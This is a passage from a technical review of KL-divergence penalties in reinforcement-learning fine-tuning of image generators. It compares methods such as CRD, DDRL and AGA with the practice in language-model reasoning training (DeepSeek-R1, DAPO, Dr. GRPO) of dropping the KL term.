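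A longer GARDO run is consistent with slow drift of this kind. Between steps 600 and 1,400 of training on text, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the object score from 0.65 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues saw more drastic drift with a reference that follows the current model as a moving average. When the reference followed quickly, the model learned faster, but its divergence from the base became large and unstable, and its images collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds.

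### A penalty that grows with the reward

Zhu and colleagues therefore combine a moving reference with a penalty towards the original base model. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which can be rearranged as

R(x) = β·log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z

The constant Z is unknown, but it is the same for all images of one prompt. Subtracting the group's average from both sides removes it, and CRD trains the model to make the two sides match. Here p_ref is the moving reference. The penalty towards the base model is separate, and its weight for each image is

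β_init·R

where R is the raw reward, between 0 and 1. An image that fails the task incurs almost no penalty, so the model can correct it freely. An image that scores well incurs nearly the full penalty, since further changes there are more likely to exploit flaws in the scorer.

CRD reached an object score of 0.93 in 360 updates. On DrawBench, it scored 22.48 on PickScore and 0.98 on ImageReward, close to the 22.37 and 1.03 that Flow-GRPO scored with its KL term. In an ablation, CRD learned faster with the reward-dependent weight than with a constant one, with little visible harm to the images.

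Zhu and colleagues also added the penalty to DiffusionNFT on the object task. The score stayed high and fewer images had white backgrounds. They support this with learning curves and sample pictures but no held-out scores, so it is hard to judge how much quality the penalty preserved.

The rule gives the same penalty to a real success and an exploit if both score 1, whereas GARDO would at least compare them on other scores. Some of the gain may also come from the penalty growing during training. Because CRD samples without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with an object score of about 0.24, and the average penalty weight grows almost fourfold as the score rises to 0.93. A penalty that grew on a fixed schedule might work just as well.

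### Measuring the divergence on data

The usual KL term compares the current model with the base model on pictures that the current model generates. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that the penalty fails once training has pushed those pictures into regions the base model never learned, because the base model's predictions there are unreliable. In one of their runs, on the video generator Cosmos2.5 with a strong penalty of β = 0.1, the divergence levelled off halfway through, but later videos still developed noisy textures.

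The DDRL method reverses the direction of the KL divergence. The usual divergence, D(model‖base), is an average over the model's own images. DDRL uses D(data‖model), which is an average over a fixed collection of images.

For example, suppose the data contain 49.5% photographs, 49.5% drawings and 1% glitches, and the base model reproduces these shares exactly.

| Model's photographs / drawings / glitches (%) | D(model‖base) | D(data‖model) |
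|---|---|---|
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 98.99 / 0.01 / 1 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

As the model nearly stops producing drawings, the usual divergence barely rises, because few drawings are left on which to compute a penalty. The data-based divergence more than doubles. With glitches, the usual divergence is the larger of the two. In theory, then, the usual divergence protects better against strange images, but only if the base model gives them a low probability. Ye and colleagues doubt that the base model's predictions are reliable enough for this.

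The data-based divergence also takes little compute and memory. Apart from a constant, it equals the ordinary pretraining loss, so DDRL adds that loss to the reward objective and doesn't keep a reference model in memory. Computing the loss once per generated sample, instead of at every trained step, brings the number of network evaluations close to that of KL-free training.

Swapping the KL penalty's direction alone would change the optimum. Ye and colleagues prove that passing the reward through the function −exp(−x) restores the usual optimum, which is proportional to p_data(x)·exp(R(x)/β). Their implementation leaves this function out, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. With the plain reward, the optimum becomes p_data(x)/(c − R(x)/β), where c is a constant. Images with equal rewards still keep their relative proportions from the data.

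In an unusually large human evaluation, fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons of videos, covering two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two reward models, and generation from text or from an image. DDRL won more comparisons than it lost in all 24 pairings. Its lead (the share won minus the share lost) ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points over the base model, 3 to 11 over DanceGRPO, and 4 to 13 over Flow-GRPO with β = 0.01. When the smaller model generated videos from text and was trained with the VideoAlign reward, Flow-GRPO ended with a reward of 0.408, the same as the base model, while DDRL reached 0.604 and DanceGRPO, which had no KL penalty, reached 0.715.

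These votes can't be attributed to the direction of the divergence alone, because training on good videos could improve the output by itself and the methods used different numbers of sampling steps. A smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium avoids the first problem, because its data came from the base model. After training on the text reward, DDRL led Flow-GRPO by 22 points and DanceGRPO by 53. Its ImageReward was 1.14, close to the base model's 1.13, while Flow-GRPO's was 1.03. DDRL's text score was slightly lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.85 for the other two.

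Generators that produce images token by token provide indirect evidence. In *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on HPS-v2.1 with the KL divergence in either direction, or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise. Jensen–Shannon scored best on most quality measures, but the differences were small. On GenEval's prompts, for instance, Janus-7B's ImageReward was 1.124 with the usual direction, 1.128 with the reverse and 1.127 with Jensen–Shannon. All three penalties used the model's own samples, so the experiment doesn't test using data instead.

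Passaro and colleagues also compare finished images, but they keep the velocity penalty and add a bonus to each image's advantage. In one version, the bonus is the image's average distance from the current model's other images for the same prompt, minus its average distance from the base model's images. This bonus favours images that differ from one another but resemble the base model's.

At an object score of 0.96, this bonus raised DreamSim diversity from 0.174 to 0.196 and reduced drift from 120 to 111, compared with RAM at the same β of 2. Training took about 39% longer to reach a score of 0.95 than it did without the bonus, but only 7% longer than with a plain penalty of β = 3, which gave less varied images. The bonus improves variety for a given training time, but it doesn't make training faster.

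### The reference changes what training rewards

A KL penalty favours whatever its reference model favours. The weights alone don't determine this, because classifier-free guidance changes a model's output considerably. A guided sampler computes one velocity with the prompt, v_c, and one without it, v_0, and follows

v_guided = γ·v_c + (1 − γ)·v_0

The standard guidance scale for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is γ = 4.5, but forward-process methods often train without guidance (γ = 1) to save computation. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Anchors Shift the Target* that the penalty in these methods then pulls towards a weak model, with an object score of 0.28 instead of the 0.63 it reaches with guidance.

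They express the difference as an extra reward. With τ as the penalty's weight:

average R − τ·KL(model ‖ guided base) = average [ R + τ·log(p_guided / p_unguided) ] − τ·KL(model ‖ unguided base)

This follows because log p_guided equals log p_unguided plus log(p_guided / p_unguided). An image that guidance makes ten times as likely gets a bonus of 2.3·τ. Using the guided reference therefore rewards images that guidance makes more likely, even if the scorer checks only objects or spelling.

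Cao and colleagues trained the generator with and without guidance, using their own method, AGA. ImageReward and the last column come from DrawBench.

| Task | Guidance in training | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | none | 0.94 | 0.54 | 21.91 |
| Objects | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 22.07 |
| Text | none | 0.94 | 0.83 | 22.23 |
| Text | 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 22.16 |
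| PickScore | none | 23.52 | 1.29 | 23.89 |
| PickScore | 4.5 | 23.57 | 1.38 | 23.87 |

The large gain in ImageReward on objects may come partly from guidance at test time, not just from the guided reference. For objects and PickScore, the model trained without guidance also made its test images without it. On text, both models used guidance in the test, and the advantage in ImageReward disappeared. Even the text comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because training with guidance also changes the images that the model learns from.

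Another comparison tests whether guidance can replace an explicit quality reward. The guided model trained only on text had an ImageReward of 0.79, against 0.58 for an unguided model trained on both text and PickScore. But the unguided model trained only on text scored 0.83, so adding PickScore seems to have lowered ImageReward, which makes the mixture a poor baseline.

Too much guidance can harm training. The base model's HPSv3 was slightly higher at γ = 6 (10.04) than at γ = 4.5 (9.96), but when Cao and colleagues trained on text at γ = 6, the colours became oversaturated and scores dropped sharply after 150 steps.

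AGA also applies a selective penalty, measured from a recent copy of the model instead of the base. Forward-process training pulls the predicted velocity towards the one that would recreate a good image and pushes it away from the one for a bad image. The push grows with distance, so many methods add a penalty towards the recent copy to stop it from growing uncontrollably. For a good image with advantage a, a penalty of weight ω places the target only a/(a + ω) of the way from the copy's prediction to the desired velocity, which is a third of the way when a = 0.5 and ω = 1.

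AGA therefore sets ω to zero for good images and to −a for bad ones, which keeps the push constant. On the text task without guidance, this rule reached 0.94, while a constant ω of 1 reached 0.61 and training without the penalty collapsed. Another rule, ω = 0.1 − a, also reached 0.94, but its ImageReward was 0.67 instead of 0.83. Its weight is negative for images with an advantage above 0.1, which moves their target past the desired velocity. Because the recent copy moves with the model, AGA still needs a separate penalty towards the base model to limit long-term drift.

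## Why did language-model reasoning training drop the KL term, and do the reasons hold for images?

By May 2025, when GRPO was first applied to image generators, language-model researchers had weakened the KL term, begun resetting its reference model and, in several influential projects, dropped the term entirely. They argued that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, that a rule-based reward is hard to exploit, and that the reference model takes up memory. These reasons only partly hold for images. The argument about rule-based rewards is the weakest for images, because training without the KL term damaged pictures more under a rule-based reward than under a learned one.

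### How the penalty faded

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a sizeable KL penalty (β = 0.04) and a trained reward model that scored each answer. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. PPO training of language models already used a KL penalty to stop the model from over-optimising its reward model. GRPO kept the penalty but moved it from the reward to the loss.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger application from the same company. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained to reason with GRPO alone, without first being trained on worked examples. The reward came from rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases, and from another rule that checked the output format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Accuracy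 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's training still had a KL term, with β at 0.001, but the current model replaced the reference every 400 steps, giving 26 rounds over the 10,400 steps. If each round had reached its optimum, the result would have been the same as keeping the original reference throughout with β at about 0.00004. For the follow-up model, R1, DeepSeek also set the clipping limit ε to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so clipping took effect only when a probability ratio passed 11.

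Longer answers may explain much of the fall in β from 0.04 to 0.001. An answer gets one reward however long it is, but its divergence from the reference adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, the total is 10 for 1,000 tokens and 300 for 30,000. With β = 0.04, the penalties would be 0.4 and 12, while a typical advantage is around 1. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536, or 32 and 64 times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*, and its β was 40 times smaller. DeepSeek doesn't give this explanation, and maximum lengths are only a rough guide to actual ones. The explanation doesn't apply to image training, where the number of sampling steps and the size of the latent stay the same throughout.

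### The removals of March 2025

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL term and explains why in one paragraph. It argues that a model being adjusted to human preferences should stay close to the initial model, but that a model learning long reasoning can diverge from it a great deal, "thus this restriction is not necessary".

That doesn't quite follow. If successful runs drift far, a penalty would have resisted the drift, but some of that drift may have been useless or harmful. The paper's ablation can't settle this because none of its steps adds or removes a KL term. It starts from plain GRPO, which scores 30 points on AIME 2024, and adds five techniques one at a time until the score reaches 50.

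Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case for dropping the KL term in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A learned reward model is trained on outputs from the reference model, so it is reliable mainly on similar outputs, and the KL term keeps the trained model close to them. A rule that checks the final answer doesn't have this limitation, so they conclude that the term is unnecessary. Removing it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Their own method, Dr. GRPO, sets β = 0 throughout. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, but they did not train a version with the penalty for comparison.

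Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, compared training with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning, using PPO instead of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. One run had a KL term in the loss, one had a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, and one had neither. The run with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its answers grew longest. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. This is direct evidence that a KL term can hold back reasoning, but the discussion doesn't give the penalty's weight, β, so it's hard to know whether a weaker penalty would have done any harm.

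Their main runs had almost nothing to keep the model close to its starting point. Each batch was used for exactly one policy update, so clipping had no effect. Even so, their 32-billion-parameter model kept its knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 83.3 to 84.9, and its score on the harder MMLU-Pro rose from 55.1 to 74.4. But these are multiple-choice tests, which can show that a model still knows chemistry but not that it still writes well, so they are closer to checking an image for objects than to measuring its quality.

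After that, leaving out the KL term became common practice, and papers could do it without testing the choice again. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, follows DAPO in leaving it out. The practice has also spread beyond rule-based rewards. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses GRPO without a KL penalty to train a model that checks mathematical proofs, with rewards from another language model that grades each check at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. By the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO, the penalty should help with a learned judge like this, so the original justification for dropping it does not cover this example of current practice.

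### The case for keeping it

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a very long training run in which NVIDIA kept the KL term. NVIDIA took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The main worry was entropy collapse, in which a model becomes so certain of each next token that its sampled answers hardly differ and GRPO has little to compare. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delayed the collapse. NVIDIA found a small KL penalty more effective and set β to 0.0001.

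Even at that strength, according to the report, the penalty can dominate the loss as the model moves away from the reference. NVIDIA therefore reset the reference and the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Scores were falling at the end of the first run, but rose again after a reset with the same settings. Later stages also changed the data, the reward and the number of samples, so the overall gains, such as 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, can't be attributed to the KL term.

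NVIDIA replies that the critics' argument applies mostly to base models that haven't had any supervised fine-tuning. If a model can already reason, that ability is worth protecting. If that is right, it matters for images, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already makes attractive pictures before reinforcement learning begins.

However, when Hu and colleagues repeated their test on a Llama 3.1 model that had already had supervised training on reasoning examples, the version without a KL loss was again the most stable and performed best at the end. A good starting point therefore doesn't guarantee that the penalty helps. The two teams may disagree because NVIDIA's penalty was so weak, but we can't check this without Hu and colleagues' β.

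| Training run | Source of the reward | KL weight β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Learned reward model | 0.04 | Starting model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Rules | 0 | None |
| DAPO | Rules | 0 | None |
| Dr. GRPO | Rules | 0 | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Rules and test programs | 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalled |
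| *AdvancedMathBench* proof checker | Language-model judge | 0 | None |

There is less evidence on diversity. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model towards a target distribution instead of maximising reward. Apart from an adjustment for answer length, the target is the reference model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is also the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9% with this method and 32.5% with GRPO. A language-model judge rated the diversity of solutions at 3.93 out of 5 with this method and 1.21 with GRPO.

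So tying a model to its reference doesn't have to reduce accuracy or variety. But the two methods differ in their whole objective, so the experiment can't show what adding a KL term to GRPO would do. Low variety also didn't necessarily mean that a model could solve fewer problems. In the same paper's coding experiment, on a different model, GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 49.5% to 52.3%.

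*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tries to solve the problem by changing the kind of penalty. One version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computing half of it on the base model's outputs and half on the current model's. The first half can still penalize the current model when it has stopped producing a type of solution. DDRL relies on the same property by measuring its divergence on a fixed collection of images.

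### Do images have to move as far?

DAPO's argument depends on how far a model must move from its base model to learn a task. Most image tasks that researchers have tested don't seem to require moving very far. In *Flow-GRPO*, the model trained with the KL penalty reached the same object score as the one trained without it, and it learned spatial layouts that the base model rarely got right.

Zhang and Liu also measured how much of the change from training the model needs for that skill. The released checkpoint stores the whole change in a low-rank adapter, so they could reduce it by multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the results on position prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella".

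| Adapter strength | Correct images | Prompts solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 100% |
| 1 | 94% | 100% |

With the adapter at half strength, the model could already solve nearly every prompt at least some of the time. If the shift in velocity is roughly proportional to the adapter's strength, the KL divergence at half strength is only about a quarter of its full-strength value, because the divergence grows with the square of the shift. At three-quarters strength, it is a little over half. The full-strength model was itself trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.04.

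DAPO's point applies more strongly when the base model almost never produces images that earn the reward. In He and colleagues' test with ten objects, a penalty of 0.04 held the model back badly, but one of 0.01 made almost no difference. The purple bear is a similar case. These results were measured in a handful of runs. They are better evidence against a strong penalty on such tasks than against any penalty at all.

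The two tasks also differ in how much of the model's output has to change. A reasoning model has to write a new kind of text, with long stretches of checking and backtracking, so most of its output changes. An image generator that learns to put a cup on the left can keep drawing cups, tables and light as it did before. This argument rests only on what the tasks involve. Nobody has measured on a common scale how far each model has to move from its starting point, and it isn't obvious what such a scale would be.

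### What a rule leaves out

The Dr. GRPO argument for dropping the KL term is that a rule-based reward stays accurate however much training changes the model, while a learned scorer may not. Rule-based image checks only partly meet this condition, because they apply their rules to the output of an object detector, CLIP or text-reading software, any of which can make mistakes on unusual images.

A perfect detector wouldn't solve the main problem, however. It would still give full marks to four giraffes on a blank, pale background.

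The measured results fit this explanation and contradict the simple argument that rule-based rewards make the KL term unnecessary. In *Flow-GRPO*'s experiments, training without the KL term sharply lowered technical quality when the reward was the rule-based object check, but raised it slightly when the reward was PickScore, which is learned. If the simple argument were right, the object check should have been the safer of the two. The comparison comes from one generator, but the gap is large, and He and colleagues also saw worse pictures after training on the object check without the KL term.

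Why doesn't mathematics suffer in the same way, given that its reward depends only on the final answer and not on the thousands of tokens of working before it?

Dropping the KL term is probably safer in reasoning training than in image training because a correct answer depends on the reasoning that leads to it. A model whose reasoning turns into nonsense will usually get the wrong result, so a reward for correct answers indirectly protects the reasoning. A reward for drawing four giraffes doesn't protect the background in the same way, because the background doesn't affect the count. The user of a maths model also mostly wants the right answer, while someone who asks for a picture of four giraffes expects much more than the right number. This is only an argument, and I know of no experiment that measures how much of what users want each reward covers.

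*DeepSeek-R1* shows that reasoning training can cause drift in things the reward doesn't cover, much as image training does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and its output was hard to read. This happened despite a KL term, though a weak one with a moving reference. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance, so the mixing may have helped slightly.

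Rules can also reject good outputs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points out that rule-based maths checkers can reject a correct answer because of variations in how units are written. DAPO's developers reduced this risk by rewriting problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they changed the problem so that the answer was a + b + c.

A maths model mostly learns a format from a mistaken rejection of this kind, but the same sort of mistake can change the content of an image. For example, GenEval's detector doesn't accept a toy as "a purple bear", and the model trained without the KL penalty drew the bear as an animal instead.

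Learned rewards remained a problem for language models too. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier stage, apparently including the KL weight, but this weak penalty evidently wasn't enough protection on its own. Image developers who train on PickScore for thousands of steps are using a learned preference reward for much longer than DeepSeek chose to.

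### Memory and tuning

Dropping the KL term saves memory when developers update all of a language model's weights, because they no longer need a reference copy of the model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that copy takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most of the image experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium train a low-rank adapter, so they need no second copy even with the KL term. Dropping the term would save memory for a large image generator if developers updated all its weights.

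Dropping the KL term may save more computation for images than for language. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, but the reference model can score the finished answer in a single parallel pass, which takes much less time than generating it. In Flow-GRPO, the reference model needs a full pass for every recorded sampling step.

Hu and colleagues give another practical reason, that a method without a KL term has fewer settings to tune. This reason applies fully to image generators. *Flow-GRPO* needs a different β for different tasks, and published values are hard to reuse because codebases scale the penalty differently. A developer who can do only one or two runs could easily pick a β that slows training badly. But the difficulty of tuning β is little evidence about whether a well-tuned penalty is worth using.

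### Randomness that a model can learn

A language model can change how random its choices are, because the network outputs the probability of every token. DAPO took advantage of this after early runs with ordinary clipping, in which the model quickly became overconfident and some groups of answers were nearly identical.

They traced part of the problem to the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Common tokens can therefore keep gaining probability while rare ones stay rare. Raising the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28, while leaving the lower limit at 0.8, kept the model's entropy higher, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38 at that step of the ablation.

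Language-model developers could drop the KL term and protect variety by raising the upper clipping limit, but this doesn't work for flow models. The noise in each sampling step has a fixed size, so the entropy of a step can't be raised. In *GRPO-Guard*'s measurements, no ratio reached the upper limit, so raising it would have had no effect. Image developers need another substitute for the KL term, such as a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group.

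Zhang and Liu also argue that if every image in a group fails, a flow model can't widen its search by adding noise, while a language model could in principle learn to try a wider range of answers. But because the noise is fixed, a flow model never completely stops exploring, whereas a language model can become almost deterministic.

The fixed noise is a mathematical fact, and DAPO measured the effect of its clipping change. A KL term may therefore be more valuable for images than for text. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because the penalty compares the means of the steps, and a flow model can change only those means.

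Variety also matters more to users of image generators than to people who want a maths problem solved. Someone with a maths problem usually reads one answer, so they would never notice if the model produced the same correct solution every time. But people often generate several pictures to compare, so a collapse in variety can make an image generator much less useful.

### Exact and estimated divergence

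For flow models, the KL term is also a better-behaved quantity. A language model's exact divergence at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Storing those probabilities for a 30,000-token answer would take about 6 gigabytes per model at two bytes each. GRPO therefore estimates the divergence from the token that the model happened to sample:

estimate = ρ − log ρ − 1

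Here ρ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The current model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.37. The estimate is 0.14 when the first token comes up and 2.39 when the second does, so it is correct on average, but each value is far off.

When this estimate is used as a training loss, its gradient is (1 − ρ) times the gradient of the log-probability. Averaged over the current model's samples, that equals the gradient of KL(reference‖current), whereas the objective contains KL(current‖reference). The reversed version penalizes the current model more strongly when it almost stops producing something that the reference would still produce. For a flow model's steps, the two divergences are equal.

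Ping and colleagues similarly compare Flow-DPPO with DPPO, the language-model method it adapts. To measure divergence from the old policy, DPPO has to simplify the vocabulary, either by reducing it to two outcomes or by keeping only the top few tokens, while Flow-DPPO needs no such simplification.

The divergence is mathematically exact, but whether that makes the KL term more useful is less clear. Wan and colleagues had to estimate the penalty from samples for their image model, which represents pictures as tokens, and the penalty still seems to have improved the pictures. So the term can work without an exact divergence. An exact divergence does remove one possible objection, that the penalty adds noise to the updates.

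### The best case for the parallel

When R1-Zero's text drifted, DeepSeek added a reward that targeted the problem instead of raising β. Image developers can do the same. The case for KL-free training is strongest when the reward covers objects, fit to the prompt and appearance, because a high score then reflects much of what the user wants and is closer to the score for a correct maths answer.

Ping and colleagues come closest to this in their runs with four rewards together (GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2), apparently without a KL term. The last three columns of the table give scores on prompts unrelated to the training task.

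| Generator | Training | GenEval2 | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 12.4 | 0.244 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 0.273 | 22.07 | 0.349 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 0.273 | 22.58 | 0.360 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | None | 25.4 | 0.254 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 0.277 | 22.62 | 0.357 |
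| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 0.282 | 22.90 | 0.368 |

Every score improved on both generators, even with Flow-GRPO's ordinary clipping. Training on several rewards seems to make a large difference. With GRPO-Guard, FLUX.2's PickScore on unrelated prompts fell after training on GenEval2 alone but rose after training on all four rewards. In DanceGRPO's results on FLUX.1, the GenEval score likewise fell after training on HPS-v2.1 alone but rose when the CLIP score was added.

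This is good evidence that a broad reward can partly replace the KL term, but the table makes KL-free training look better than it is, for two reasons. First, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 were all training rewards, so only the prompts are new, and the scores can't reveal faults that these three models don't detect. Second, the generators started from a low level, which can hide some of the damage from training, as with FUDOKI. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's starting PickScore is about 1.7 points below what *Flow-GRPO* reports for the same model on its own test prompts, probably because Ping and colleagues sampled without guidance.

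These rewards don't measure variety, even in combination, because each one scores a single image. In DanceGRPO, artists preferred the trained models' pictures, but different seeds on FLUX tended to give similar images. Mathematics has no real equivalent of this problem, because a user who has the right answer rarely needs a different one.

A small KL penalty also raised FLUX.2's final GenEval2 score in Ping and colleagues' own setup, even with all four rewards in use.
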